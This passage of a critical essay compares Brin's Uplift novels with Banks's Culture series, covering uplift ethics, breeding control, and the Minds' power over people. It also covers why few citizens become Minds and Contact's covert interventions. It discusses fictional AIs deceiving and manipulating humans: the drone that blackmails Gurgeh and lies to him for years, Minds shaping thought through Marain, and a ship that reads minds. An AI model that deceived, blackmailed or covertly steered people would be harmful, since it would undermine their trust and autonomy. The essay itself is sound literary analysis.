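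The strain is too much for some of the crew. The dolphins' uplift is incomplete, and under stress they can lose their speech and revert to older instincts. The crew splits into factions, and the vice-captain, Takkata-Jim, turns against Creideiki. Alan Brown (2017) observes in *Dolphins and Chimps and Aliens, Oh My!* that humans had pushed the dolphins to think for themselves without anticipating this much stress. They also had not anticipated the actions of Ignacio Metz, a human geneticist on board who had illegally given some of the dolphins genes from other species, including the orca, a natural enemy.

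The mutiny is weak evidence that the dolphins were unready. Human crews have mutinied too, and Metz, a scientist aboard, had secretly tampered with the dolphin crew's heredity. Creideiki is an excellent captain, but human advisers are always close by, and after an injury damages Creideiki's speech, Baskin ends up in charge of the ship. A reader can fairly suspect Brin of favoring the humans here. Vint (2007), in *Animals and Animality from the Island of Doctor Moreau to Brin's Uplift Universe*, notes that humans remain the central heroes of a series that is supposed to be about equality between species.

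Brin had already shown a gentler kind of pressure in the first chapter of *Sundiver*, which Worlds Without End reproduces on its *Sundiver* page. Demwa is training a young dolphin called Makakai as they leap about the ocean in mechanical whale suits. Her rockets fire only if she gives the command in English, and to keep things fair he has to whistle his in Trinary, a dolphin language. She would much rather play, and tells him in rapid Trinary not to be a spoilsport. He replies that she'll need English "if you ever want your children to go into space".

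The scene is affectionate, and Makakai ends it by shooting past Demwa on a column of flame, jeering in English. But the exercise is meant to wean her from the "Whale-Dream", the older dolphin state of mind. Demwa assumes that her children should want to go into space and should get there by becoming more like him.

### Who may have children

The chimpanzees of Garth have much more freedom than most galactic clients have. Fiben Bolger, a chimpanzee pilot, went to university with Robert. He finds humans rather funny, and reflects that they never raised his people to be reverent. Educated chimps like to tease humans by "talking grunt", and the better sort of human takes it well.

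Fiben needs a card, however, before he can father a child. The Neo-Chimpanzee Uplift Board grades chimps by the quality of their genes. Fiben's card is blue, so he can join any marriage group and have children with minimal genetic counselling. Only a white card ranks higher. A respectable family whose adults all hold green clearances has invited him to join their group marriage, and he can't tell whether they like him or his card. Probationers, who rank lowest, may not have children at all, and some side with the Gubru during the occupation.

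The cards are used for selective breeding, one of the main tools of uplift. Chimps, like dolphins, can still lose their speech in a crisis, which they find deeply humiliating. If humans gave up control of breeding now, the species might stop improving or even slip back, but keeping control means continuing to make decisions that most people regard as private. This is more troubling for a modern reader because twentieth-century officials in several American states and European countries sterilised people they judged unfit to reproduce, and also claimed to be improving the stock.

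A galactic visitor might not see much difference between the two kinds of patron. Chimpanzee guards open the doors of a ministry for an alien ambassador, much as Kwackoo servants open a ceremonial door for the Gubru official. A chimpanzee gardener tends the lawn at Government House, and the officers who give Fiben his orders are human. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that the slave of a kind master is still unfree, even if the master never interferes, because he could do so at any time. Humans treat their clients far better than the Pila do, but by Pettit's standard they have given up little of their power over them, since they could still withdraw Fiben's card whenever they chose.

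Fiben wonders whether humans should have meddled with apes at all. He thinks apes might have been just as happy in the forest, where he could at least scratch when he itched. He is sealed in a badly fitting spacesuit at the time, waiting to fight a war he didn't start, so this may not be his settled opinion. Still, it counts in the humans' favour that they made a client able to question what they did.

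In the series, gorillas come closest to giving consent. Scientists on Garth have been uplifting them in secret, against galactic law. At a ceremony, the gorillas choose the Thennanin as their patrons over the humans who uplifted them. The Thennanin are a stern and honourable alien species officially at war with Earth, and the gorillas' choice turns them into allies of the humans. The gorillas have a real choice of patron, but they don't have the option of having none.

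### The species nobody raised

Humans are the first "wolfling" species in more than fifty million years. Most humans believe they evolved intelligence by themselves. Most galactics consider this impossible and assume that some unknown patron began uplifting humans and then criminally abandoned them. Brin leaves open which view is right.

In Brin's galactic society, those who claim to have helped a species' ancestors also claim a right to its obedience. If humans had not already uplifted two species when they met the galactics, another species would probably have taken them over as clients, or the great powers might have destroyed them for the harm they had done to Earth's wildlife. In the later novels, a group of alien swindlers called the Rothen claim to be humanity's lost patrons, and some humans join a cult that believes them.

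Humans also behave differently from species with patrons. Like the people of Clarke's Golden Age, Brin's galactics have little interest in research, and most would rather look something up in the Library than discover it themselves. His humans use the Library as little as they can, build their own inferior spaceships, and rely on calculus, which the rest of the galaxy neither knows nor trusts. On Garth, Robert proudly shows Athaclena some forest vines that carry nutrients between pools. The Z'Tang, an older species, had recorded this when they surveyed the planet, but they didn't notice that the vines slowly move in search of new minerals. That discovery might help save the planet's ecology.

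Athaclena accuses him of gloating, and she has a point. Some of humanity's celebrated independence serves to keep up morale. Brin explains that Earth's psychologists encourage contempt for the Library because they fear that humans would otherwise develop a crushing inferiority complex. Despite this pride, the best ships in Earth's fleet were bought from aliens.

The novels also cannot show that species without guardians really are more inventive, because Brin decided that they would be. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction traces his ambitious, fast-moving humans to the traditions of American science fiction's Golden Age. His argument outside fiction is rather different. In *Toward sapience*, a response to Jean-Pierre Rospars, Brin (2021) doubts Rospars's view that evolution tends naturally towards human intelligence and beyond. He says that apes, dolphins, elephants, sea lions, crows, parrots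 and octopuses have all reached roughly the same level and seem stuck beneath the same "glass ceiling". Only humans have broken through in four billion years, and they nearly died out several times.

This argument relies on evidence from a single planet, and nobody has identified what causes the ceiling. But if Brin is right, wolflings are possible but extremely rare, so a clever species left to develop on its own would nearly always stay at its current level.

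### Should people uplift real animals?

Brin thinks that patrons should at least want to uplift other species. On *David Brin's worlds of Uplift*, he imagines humans, having developed higher intelligence themselves, helping apes and dolphins to do the same, and he argues that a wider range of minds makes a civilisation wiser. In the introduction to a new edition of *Startide Rising*, he likens uplift to parenthood. Earlier writers such as Mary Shelley and H. G. Wells had assumed that humans would abuse the creatures they made. Brin admired those stories but thought that the idea had been exhausted, so he asked what would happen if people with modern liberal values uplifted a species and gave it rights of citizenship and places on their councils.

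Others have argued for an outright duty to uplift animals. In *All Together Now* (2008), the Canadian futurist George Dvorsky draws on John Rawls's idea of choosing a society's rules without knowing what position one will have in it. Dvorsky reasons that someone who might turn out to be an ape would want apes to have the abilities they need to take part in that society. But whoever is choosing already reasons like a human and values what humans value. An ape with enough food, company and forest may not be missing anything that matters to apes.

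The bioethicist Sarah Chan argued more carefully in *Should We Enhance Animals?* (2009) that if enhancing humans can be a moral obligation, then enhancing animals can be one too. This challenges people who favour human enhancement and have never thought about other species, but it does not apply to those who deny that anyone must enhance humans. Even those who accept the argument still have to show that a particular change would be good for the animal. More intelligence might not be, since a dolphin that could understand captivity would not necessarily suffer less in it.

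The economist Miles Kimball, in *The Moral Duty of Uplift (in David Brin's Sense)* (2020), would modify a species just enough for it to write novels and make other art. His candidates are bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas, dolphins and octopuses. Humans would learn from these novels what it is like to be something else, and he considers love for those who are different the highest kind of love. He concedes that people may not be ready for this while they still find it hard to love one another. He responds to the objection that uplift is playing God by saying that nobody else is available to do it.

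Opponents of uplift can argue that no animal is able to consent to it. Defenders usually reply that children don't consent to being educated either, and that an uplifted ape could tell us afterwards whether it was glad. The comparison with children is limited, because schooling helps a child towards an adulthood it would have reached anyway, whereas an ape would never have been able to write novels without uplift. It is also somewhat circular to seek approval from a mind one has designed, especially if one designed it to be agreeable. One might argue instead that uplift wrongs nobody, because the uplifted individuals would not otherwise have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, after the work of Derek Parfit. But the argument proves too much, since one could also use it to excuse the Pila, whose servants owe their existence to the programme that bound them.

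Suffering in the early generations seems to me a harder objection to answer than consent, and Brin doesn't try to answer it away.

Brin writes in the same introduction that there will be pain even if humans do almost everything right and act out of love. The genetics suggests why. People with only one working copy of a gene called FOXP2 struggle with speech and language, and the chimpanzee version differs from the human one in two small details. Changing those details would not give a chimpanzee language, and it might produce an animal that no longer fits among chimpanzees and can't yet live as anything else. Many generations of such animals could live before any of them benefited. Brin expects somebody to try regardless, in a secret laboratory if the law forbids it, and would prefer the work to happen in the open. Openness would probably prevent some cruelty, but it wouldn't compensate the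 early generations for what they went through.

Patrons may also remake other species in their own image, a worry Brin has openly acknowledged. In a guest post for Dvorsky's blog, which *David Brin on Uplift* (2009) quotes, he described his dolphins and chimps as torn between ancient instincts and a "new template being imposed upon them" by their patrons. Kimball would change as little as possible, but his own test is whether the animals can write novels, a human art form that an octopus might have no use for. A passage from *The Uplift War* suggests a more modest duty. Other species may one day become thinking beings too, and humans may be judged by how well they looked after the Earth in the meantime. People could meet that obligation by leaving habitats alone, but if the glass ceiling is as hard as Brin believes, they might wait a very long time for another thinking species.

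Kimball shares the common fear that uplifted animals might make war on humans. He proposes to "domesticate" them as well, breeding them to be nonviolent, at least towards people, as humans once turned wolves into dogs. He compares this to Asimov's First Law of Robotics. The precaution is understandable, but it would create a species that could never defend itself against its makers, however badly they behaved. Its good treatment would depend entirely on human goodwill for as long as both species lasted.

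### When the work is finished

Culla has received speech, science and a place in interstellar society from his patrons, yet he would rather fall into the Sun than let them find him out. Raising someone's abilities can evidently be a very effective way to dominate them, because the patron decides what the client will be good at, what it will want and whom it will thank.

Human law limits this danger by ending most of parents' power over a child at about eighteen, whether or not the parents think the child is ready. A court can step in sooner if they abuse that power. The galactic indenture also has an end date, but it is so remote that no living client can hope to reach it, and the patron controls the preparations. A better arrangement would need a much shorter term, examiners who don't depend on patrons, and a way for clients to say they have had enough. It would also need to provide help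 for newly freed species that got into trouble, which the Bururalli did not have.

Brin's humans don't require the species they uplift to serve an indenture, but they still regulate those species' breeding through the Uplift Board. They trust Fiben, a neo-chimpanzee, to take an ancient warship into battle after two weeks with its manuals, yet he has to carry a blue card that shows his breeding rights.

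## What do the Culture's Minds give people, and why do so few become Minds?

People in the Culture decide for themselves when to conceive, which sex to be and roughly how long to live. They don't need a card like Fiben's to have a child, and the machines that look after them want no service in return. Banks's Minds are much better than the Overlords or the Pila in what they provide, how honest they are and why they help. They are easier to criticise over parity, because hardly any people in the Culture try to catch up with them, despite living beside these enormously more intelligent beings in a society that can rewrite genes and copy personalities.

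### Daily life

Machines too simple to be conscious do the Culture's dull work, and any work people do is hard to tell from a hobby. Most people live on Orbitals, artificial rings about three million kilometres across that orbit a star. Each Orbital can hold some fifty billion people.

In his essay, Banks describes the bodies of Culture people at length. They can switch off pain and recover fully from injuries that would kill or cripple anyone today. Glands in the nervous system release drugs on command, without side effects or physical addiction. In *The Player of Games*, a professional game-player called Gurgeh uses one named Sharp Blue to help him think, and in *Matter* an agent takes "quickcalm" to put off her distress until she is out of danger. Anyone can change sex by steadily wanting to for about a year. Women can choose when to ovulate and can pause a pregnancy.

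Banks admitted that some of this was wish-fulfilment, but he also gave it a political use. If a society treated one sex worse than the other, people would gradually change to the other, and the imbalance would create pressure for reform. If most people chose to spend most of their time drugged, everyone would know that something was wrong with ordinary life. Culla's patrons had no such warning. The drug glands may give a less reliable warning than Banks hoped, since a mildly unhappy person who takes something for it looks much like a happy one.

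Childhood and adolescence in the Culture last about as long as they do now. People then spend three centuries with the body of someone in their mid-twenties, before ageing more quickly and dying at about 350 to 400.

They also vote. Any citizen, human or machine, can propose a ballot on any issue, and everyone the outcome may affect has one vote. Norman, in *The Culture of ‘The Culture’*, retells a case from *Look to Windward* in which a man on the Orbital of Masaq' wants to build a cable-car line across a wilderness. The Mind that runs the Orbital won't build it for him, because it designed the area to be wild, but it lends him design time and factory capacity. Opponents calling themselves the Preservationeers begin to undo his work. After a long series of votes, including votes on who may vote, the inhabitants let him finish on condition that he never does it anywhere else, and the Mind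 accepts the result despite its own different view.

### What the Minds keep

A Mind at the centre of an Orbital, known as its Hub, usually runs the transport, factories, communications and traffic control. It also carries out what people vote for. Humans take turns as liaison officers, but they have little executive power and the Hub can manage without them. Banks says the Culture tries to keep power away from anyone who wants it. The Hub speaks to the inhabitants through millions of humanlike bodies called avatars, and could in principle talk to every person on the Orbital at once while keeping everything running.

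Norman argues that the Minds amount to a state, responsible for health care, defence and internal security. They can watch every habitat at all times. People overlook this state because it taxes nobody and its work blends into the surroundings. Jacobs (2009), in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, goes further and writes that all power remains with the Minds.

The cable cars suggest this is a little too strong, and the war with the Idirans, a religious warrior species, is stronger evidence. According to Banks, ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight at all, and those that disagreed with the majority declared themselves neutral and broke away as the Peace faction. No government on Earth offers its citizens anything similar. But strategy was left to those who could think fast enough to run the war. Aboard ship, people have less say even in small things. Banks writes that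 the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when their guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova, or more parkland.

Gurgeh complains that the individual is obsolete: "We don't matter, so we're safe." Norman replies that people in the Culture are free because nobody can gain much control over anyone else. That is a good answer if Gurgeh misses power over others, but a weaker one if he misses having any effect at all, since people who can do little harm to such a secure society may not be able to do it much good either.

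### Passengers, pets and parasites

Banks was describing life on starships when he called humans something between "passengers, pets and parasites", but most Culture people live on Orbitals. He also applied the phrase to drones, independent machines about as intelligent as humans, so humans' low position comes from being much less able than Minds, not from being made of flesh.

The words "passenger", "pet" and "parasite" each partly fit the Culture's people. Like passengers, they don't steer the ship, but they choose which one to board and can get off. A ship probably carries them for the same reason an owner keeps a pet, mainly because they are nice to have around. Like parasites, they take from their host and give nothing useful back, but hosts generally get rid of parasites if they can, and the Minds never try to get rid of people, though they easily could.

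Some readers think the Culture's humans are the Minds' pets, given stimulating surroundings and excellent care but almost no say over anything important. Unlike pets, though, these humans can vote, argue with the Minds and move to another star system. The comparison works better for the gap in ability, although a Mind could presumably make its humans far more intelligent, something a dog's owner can't do. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay about the Culture, Julian Morrison found it strange that people didn't ask for this, since they could reasonably expect to get it.

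### Slightly better brains

Banks says that people in the Culture are genetically altered to be significantly, "though not immensely", more intelligent than unaltered humans. He mentions thousands of other alterations, but most of those he describes improve health, senses or pleasure rather than intelligence.

Machine intelligence has had no such limit. In a passage of *Look to Windward* that Norman quotes, early AIs, which turn out not to be particularly hard to create, design their own successors, sometimes without their makers' knowledge. So the gap opened because machines kept improving while people chose to stay roughly as they were. Norman describes Culture people as transhuman, meaning they have extended their abilities but are still recognisably human.

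In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Yudkowsky finds it hard to understand why so few people in the Culture become Minds. It seems obvious to him that people ought to grow into Minds over time. Instead, they don't appear to get any smarter as they age, and they die after about four hundred years. He suspects that these two facts are related, since a person who has stopped growing may well run out of reasons to keep living.

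### The ways out of an ordinary life

The Culture offers several alternatives to an ordinary life and death. None of them leads clearly to becoming a Mind.

Some people choose biological immortality, replacing whatever wears out and never beginning the final ageing. The oldest known citizen, QiRia in *The Hydrogen Sonata*, has spent an immensely long life on music. Norman judges him by two conditions from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who held that an endless life is appealing only if the person stays the same person and still finds it attractive. QiRia seems to satisfy both. His mind is still human, and he has learned things about sound that he could not have learned in an ordinary lifetime.

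Others have their personalities transcribed into AIs. Banks says that these people die happy, "feeling they continue to exist elsewhere", which leaves open whether they do. A copy might have all the memories of the original without being the same person. Banks doesn't say that the copy becomes more intelligent. The copy would probably be easier to extend than a brain, so transcription looks like the most promising first step towards becoming a Mind, but he never describes the next step. The Culture can also record a personality and put it into a new body after a fatal accident, but this only restores people to what they were before.

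Storage is a long sleep during which nobody grows. In *Excession*, some sleepers ask to wake when something especially interesting is happening, and others for a single day after a hundred years. A sleeper might wake to find that everyone else had become a Mind, but would then be far behind them.

Subliming is the most drastic choice. A person, a Mind or, more often, a whole civilisation leaves the physical universe for a higher form of existence, and very little useful information ever comes back. At the end of *The Hydrogen Sonata*, a people called the Gzilt Sublime together, and a sect called the Sublimers believes that everybody should. The Culture could have Sublimed up to eight thousand years earlier, but most of it has refused. Norman explains that Banks gives a moral reason in *Excession*. Goodness, fairness and justice cease to matter to those who have Sublimed, and the Culture would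 have to abandon its work for others.

The Minds, though far above the people they look after, also stop short of what they could be. In *Look to Windward*, Banks writes that perfect AIs always Sublime, so the Culture makes its Minds slightly imperfect to ensure that they stay.

### Was Subliming an afterthought?

Yudkowsky dismisses Subliming as "an obvious later graft". In the discussion under his essay, he points out that in *Consider Phlebas*, the first novel, the Culture is advancing its technology as fast as it can to beat the Idirans. He asks why neither side made itself much more intelligent and won, if it could easily have done so. He refuses to count *Excession*, published nine years later, as part of the series.

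A reader called luzr answered that *Consider Phlebas* already contained a Sublimed species, the Dra'Azon, who guard the planet where a lost Mind is hiding. Yudkowsky, who had just reread the novel, replied that Banks never uses the word there, and that the Dra'Azon are simply much older and more powerful than the Culture, as ancient aliens in science fiction often are. Another reader pointed out that Subliming would be useless in a war, because those who do it stop caring about this universe.

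Both sides are partly right. The first novel, in a passage Norman quotes, describes the Dra'Azon as "long retired from the normal, matter-based life of the galaxy", so the idea of leaving was present from the start, but the idea that the Culture could follow them whenever it liked came later. Banks also said that he began to think properly about Subliming only when he wrote the last novel, partly because readers kept asking him about it. Yudkowsky is probably right about how the books were written. Still, authors may add to their own inventions, and the objection about the war fails if everyone who Sublimes deserts.

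A narrower version of his complaint still holds. Subliming explains where extremely ambitious people might go, but not why so few of them stop partway, well above other humans and still living among them.

### Why people stay as they are

Banks attributes the rarity of people becoming Minds partly to fashion. The Culture has passed through ages when people spent much of their lives in virtual worlds, and others when they altered themselves into various physical sub-species. He dates the stories he had written by then to between about 1300 and 2100 AD, when people have returned, "probably temporarily", to a more classical relationship with their machines and their genes. This explanation is plausible up to a point, since tastes do move together. But Banks puts the population at thirty trillion. If even one person in a million ignored the fashion, thirty million people would be on their way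 to becoming Minds, and a few of them might be expected to appear in ten books.

A commenter called Ramarren suggested a better explanation. People who want more than the Culture provides leave by Subliming, before they can influence anyone else. The people who remain were happy to stay human, and they bring up their children to think the same. If so, their contentment is weak evidence that staying human is best for people in general, because those who disagreed have left.

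The Culture's attitude to death also discourages very long lives. Its people regard death as part of life and believe that it gives life shape. Some choose to live on, but others consider it bad manners to pretend that death is unnatural. Manners matter a good deal because the Culture has no laws, and the usual penalty for bad manners is not being invited to things. Banks told a London audience in 2012 that people would eventually get bored and want an end. According to Norman, he added that anyone who lives forever takes up "a lot of real estate", although the Culture can make more living space by building Orbitals from a solar system's spare comets.

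Some readers find this acceptance of death appalling. They argue that a society able to cure any disease should treat fatal boredom as another, perhaps with a drug that restores curiosity, and should at least keep a copy of everyone who dies. Others reply that no human has ever lived for four centuries, so nobody can know how it feels, and the Culture has to trust people who say they have had enough. Either way, this philosophy concerns only how long people live. Someone could grow steadily more intelligent for three hundred years and then die at the usual age, so a belief in the value of death can't explain why people's minds stay so nearly human.

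Free choice explains more of why so few people become Minds. Many contented adults today would turn down an operation that made them geniuses but strangers to their friends. Someone who grew into a Mind would lose interest in most of what they now enjoy and might not be the same person, much the same doubt that Greely raised about Clarke's children. A Mind's life is also not obviously better. Morrison compared it to being "a celestial truck driver" who tinkers with other people's civilisations out of boredom.

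The Culture also lets people choose to have less. In "The State of the Art", Dervley Linter, a Culture agent on a secret visit to Earth in the 1970s, has nearly all his enhancements removed so he can live and grow old as an ordinary human. His colleague Diziet Sma thinks this is foolish, but nobody stops him. When muggers stab him, Sma and the drones watching over them could easily save him, but he raises a hand, apparently to tell them not to, and they let him die.

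There is a simpler explanation outside the story. Banks couldn't write superhuman characters because, as one commenter put it, he had only a human brain to run them on. Jacobs makes a related point about plots, which are hard to construct around perfectly nice people who can have whatever they want. Readers mostly meet the Minds through their avatars, their conversation and the names they give their ships, such as *Experiencing a Significant Gravitas Shortfall*. The demands of fiction must be a large part of why so few people become Minds. Novels need characters whose thoughts a reader can follow, and Banks would soon have had too few of them if most of the Culture's people had become Minds. Because he had this professional reason to keep his people human, their preferences are weak evidence of what real people would choose if they could become something greater.

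### Horza and other critics

Bora Horza Gobuchul, the main character of *Consider Phlebas*, is a shape-changer who works for the Idirans. He doesn't share their religion, but he sides with them because they are at least living creatures, whereas machines rule the Culture. He expects the Minds to notice one day how "wasteful and inefficient" their humans are.

The Minds are still keeping people around in *Surface Detail*, which takes place about sixteen centuries later. Horza is right that humans are inefficient company for a Mind, but he assumes that a machine must care about efficiency. Banks says the Culture's AIs are built to want to live, to experience things and to understand them. After Horza dies, the Mind he hunts throughout *Consider Phlebas* takes his name out of respect.

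His other complaint, about who rules, doesn't depend on the prediction. People in the Culture are safe because the Minds continue to like them. By Pettit's standard, that leaves them dependent on their guardians' goodwill, however long it lasts.

More recent critics argue that the Culture is a dystopia. They observe that its trillions of people, drawn from several species, disagree remarkably little. Even Gurgeh, who counts as a misfit, shares nearly all of the Culture's values. Its cults are tame, and nobody raises an army of clones, though nothing obvious prevents it. They conclude that the Minds must be controlling the population through either superb propaganda or genetic engineering.

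Banks accepted part of the genetic claim. In a 1996 interview with *Wired*, which Jacobs quotes, he said that people in the Culture had altered their inheritance to make themselves "relatively sane and rational". But their descendants had no say in it and, like Brin's clients, can't easily tell which of their feelings someone else chose for them. The argument from the characters' similar opinions is weaker, because a few dozen characters are a tiny sample of thirty trillion, and because Banks also mentions the Peace faction, people with extremely altered bodies, and would-be emperors who spend their time in elaborate war games.

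The critics' best evidence is Marain, the language that Minds designed for the Culture. In *The Player of Games*, Gurgeh travels to the cruel empire of Azad, where he constantly speaks the local language. Flere-Imsaho, the drone accompanying him, has already heard that Culture people are liable to think and behave differently if they go too long without Marain, and it sees his attitudes change. After Gurgeh starts speaking Marain again, he finds himself playing the empire's board game as the Culture would, with authority spread widely among his pieces instead of arranged in a hierarchy. Jacobs calls the language a subtle but immensely powerful training in correct ideology. He also suspects that the Minds are much better at managing people who speak their language and use their drugs than at managing anyone else.

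The drone suspects that Marain is overrated. But it turns out to be the novel's narrator and has deceived Gurgeh for most of the story, so its opinion isn't fully reliable evidence for either side. Banks says that some Culture people don't speak Marain and many outsiders do. All languages carry assumptions and all parents pass on values, but Marain's designers were far more intelligent than its speakers and knew what effect they wanted. This is good evidence that the Minds influence how people think, but not that they use this influence to stop people from becoming Minds, because the episode doesn't involve intelligence or enhancement.

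### What holds the Minds back

The Minds could easily read people's thoughts but regard it as forbidden. Banks said in an interview that only one ship had ever done it. The other ships have given that ship, the *Grey Area* in *Excession*, an obscene nickname, but they don't stop it. Manners evidently restrain Minds much as they restrain people. The ban makes it harder for Minds to steer people secretly, but perhaps not much harder, since a Mind that has watched billions of people for centuries can probably guess a great deal. According to Jacobs, citizens can also tell the Minds to stop listening to them, and the Minds appear to obey, at least for a time.

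People are also free to leave for another civilisation, but they lose access to the Culture's technology, and Contact makes sure that they don't arrive with too great an advantage over their new neighbours. That is a serious loss for someone used to perfect health. The Peace faction got better terms, since it left with millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals. Those terms make the Culture's people seem less like the Minds' pets, because owners rarely let pets leave with their property.

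The Minds value the judgement of a few humans. Fal 'Ngeestra, in *Consider Phlebas*, is a Referrer, someone with such unusual insight that the Culture brings her problems it can't otherwise solve. Some defenders of the Minds point to such people, and one commenter on Yudkowsky's essay takes her role as proof that the Minds respect people. It does show that the Minds will listen to a human who has something to tell them. But there are only a handful of Referrers among trillions of people, and their talent does nothing for everyone else's standing.

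The same commenter argues that humans need the Minds because ambitious people have wrecked one civilisation after another and something has to keep them in check. Other defenders say that a person whose life depended on a game of chess would be sensible to let the best program choose the moves. The chess argument is a good reason to let the Minds run a war, but it doesn't justify people remaining weak players when they could become strong ones.

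### The urge not to feel useless

Banks thought people in the Culture lacked something. In *Consider Phlebas*, he writes that the Culture can meet every desire from its own resources except "the urge not to feel useless", which its humans and machines share. In his later essay, he says the Minds' desire for new experience largely replaces this need, while humans would find a life of only enjoyment slightly empty.

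More abundance can't make people feel needed. A Mind can make whatever anyone asks for, but everything it makes leaves people one thing fewer to make for each other. It could deliberately leave some jobs for people to do. Banks says the Culture can adjust the amount of human supervision in its factories to suit the number of people who want to do it. Such work may be pleasant, but anyone who realises the job exists for their own benefit probably won't feel needed.

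Jacobs finds other things that the Minds cannot give people. In *Look to Windward*, anyone can have a flawless virtual version of a great concert, but people want so badly to be there in person that they trade favours for seats, inviting people they can't stand to dinner and even agreeing to go camping with them. The Orbital's Mind remarks that they have reinvented money. Gurgeh, who can have almost any object, cheats at a game because he wants a particular victory and isn't certain of getting it.

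Jacobs takes this as a sign that people need struggle more than Banks wanted to admit. Banks told CNN that most of the struggle in people's lives was pointless and boring, and that he would happily trade it away. In "The State of the Art", Sma also rejects the idea that suffering makes a life more authentic. Banks's position is consistent, because people can want to be useful without wanting to suffer, just as a retired doctor may miss her patients without wishing she were ill or poor.

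Banks's remedy is Contact's work for less advanced civilisations. But Contact is a very small part of the Culture, and most citizens rarely meet one of its ships. They feel useful "vicariously", in Banks's word, through good deeds that other people and Minds do far from home.

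## Does the Culture help weaker civilisations to grow?

Most of the good deeds that let the Culture's citizens feel useful take place among less advanced civilisations. Contact finds and studies these societies and, if it thinks it wise, tries to change them. Special Circumstances, its covert branch, does the work that involves lying, blackmail or killing. According to Wrong Questions' *A Political History of the Future* (2018), it sometimes nudges a society towards more equal government, and sometimes organises a coup or a civil war, hoping for better results later.

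Contact's declared aims sound much gentler. Banks writes in his essay that it tries to help civilisations "develop their own potential as a whole", without taking away their most gifted people or turning them into miniature Cultures. The Culture generally doesn't encourage immigration either, because that looks too much like colonialism in disguise, although individuals and even whole civilisations occasionally join. The Overlords never offered humanity such help, and Brin's patrons require a hundred thousand years of service in return for it. If Contact kept to these aims, the societies it helped would become more capable while still governing themselves and remaining recognisably different from the Culture.

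### Proving that interference works

Banks first invented the Culture as an employer for Zakalwe, the mercenary in *Use of Weapons*, whom he wanted to put on the side of the good guys. He told Roberts (2014) in an interview that the Culture's dirty work had to be justified, always by something to do with statistics. The Culture had to be able to prove that it was generally doing the right thing, even when it interfered without permission. He was blunter in an interview with Wilson (2008), saying that the Culture never fiddles the figures and that, since it can prove that interference works, it would be wrong to do nothing.

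Banks doesn't describe the calculation. Presumably Contact compares societies it has steered with similar ones it left alone, and counts the wars, famines and early deaths in each over several centuries. The comparison is fair only if the two groups started out alike. If Contact mostly picks societies that are easy to help, those societies might have done better even without its help. Somebody also has to decide what counts as better. Nearly everyone would welcome fewer famines, but when a people gives up its gods or its monarchy, some of its members will consider that a loss.

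Diziet Sma, who recruits Zakalwe, is less confident than her author. Jacobs quotes her telling him that Special Circumstances thinks it can prove it is right "but we can never be sure". She compares its work to a black hole, where the normal laws break down. Zakalwe says some people might call this a good excuse for bad behaviour, and she concedes they might be right. A former Contact agent in Banks's short story "A Gift from the Culture" has left for similar reasons. Sawyer (2008), in *Utopias Module Week 12*, quotes his complaint that Contact's morality sometimes meant starting wars and assassinating people, which it was supposed to stop others doing.

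### Earth, the planet left alone

In "The State of the Art", a Contact ship called the *Arbitrary* studies Earth in 1977. Sma wants the Culture to intervene, while her colleague Li recommends destroying the planet. The ship does neither. It leaves Earth alone as a control, so that Contact can compare it with the worlds it helps.

Contact's statistics would be worthless if it didn't leave some planets alone, as it does Earth. But doctors who run a trial ask their patients for consent, which nobody asks of Earth, and they stop early if the treatment works so well that withholding it would be cruel. If Contact has already proved that interference works, as Banks told Wilson, then it seems to be withholding a known remedy from four billion people living under the threat of nuclear war. If it hasn't, then its coups elsewhere are experiments on people who never volunteered. The ship asks how anyone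 can be sure of doing the right thing, so it may doubt that good average results predict what would happen on one unusual planet.

Dervley Linter, the agent who gives up his enhancements to live on Earth, thinks its people are better off without help. He says they have hope, while the Culture has statistics. But for most of the time he is admiring their hardships, he can still call on a starship, unlike the people around him.

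### Bringing down an empire

In *The Player of Games*, Contact treats the empire of Azad very differently. The empire chooses its emperor through a board game so complex that it resembles life. Contact wants the regime gone and needs somebody who can play. A drone blackmails the game player Gurgeh into making the journey by threatening to expose his cheating at home. Gurgeh doesn't realise that he is there to help destroy the empire. Banks reveals only on the last page that the blackmailer and the drone that accompanies Gurgeh are the same machine.

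The drone shows Gurgeh secret broadcasts of torture, which the empire's elite watch for pleasure, and he stops thinking of Azad as merely an interesting opponent. In comments on his web page *The Player of Games was published in 1988*, Banks explains that in the last match Gurgeh lets the emperor appear to take him over, knowing that the Culture's values will then take over the empire from inside, as Rome absorbed its invaders. The emperor understands this and goes mad. The game had held his state together, and the state collapses when he loses.

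The people whom the empire tortured and enslaved gain a great deal from its fall, but it is much less clear that they have grown. Nobody in Azad planned the change or learned from it how to govern, and Banks follows Gurgeh home instead of showing what they build. The Culture has removed an obstacle to their development, which may be the most valuable thing an outsider can do, but its plan depended on deceiving one of its own citizens for years.

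### The doctor and the bodyguard

Banks wrote *Inversions* to answer a question about how the Culture actually intervenes, which he said nobody had asked him. The novel can pass for a medieval fantasy, and the Culture never appears by name. Vosill, a mysteriously skilled physician, treats the king of Haspidus. In another country, DeWar is bodyguard to General UrLeyn, who killed his own king and now rules as Protector. DeWar tells stories about a magical land where "every man was a king, every woman a queen" (quoted in HILOBROW's *Diamond Age 75 (52)*). In these stories, two friends fall out over whether to help less fortunate peoples or leave them alone, and the reader gradually suspects that DeWar is talking about Vosill and himself.

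Vosill gives the king advice along with his medicine, and several of her enemies die in ways nobody can explain. On another page of his website, *Inversions was published in 1998*, Banks sums up the method by saying that useful people survive and troublesome ones disappear. DeWar only tries to keep his employer, the Protector, alive. He fails, and civil war follows the assassination. An essay in Sci Phi Journal compares him to a lone cowboy with no organisation supporting him.

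Haspidus does better, so Banks appears to favour Vosill. But this compares only two countries, and hers happened to have a king who would listen. Her secret killings are also hard to defend to anyone who thinks that even guilty people deserve a trial. Still, her intervention comes closest of all these to Contact's stated aims, because the king makes his own decisions, Haspidus is not turned into a small copy of the Culture, and the kingdom carries on after she leaves.

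### The war on Chel

In *Look to Windward*, the Chelgrians are a species descended from predators and divided by a rigid caste system. The Culture's Contact section thought that caste was holding them back, so it secretly encouraged a movement for equality. The movement succeeded, and the lower castes gained control of the army and used it to take revenge on the castes above them. The fighting ended only when the Culture confessed what it had done.

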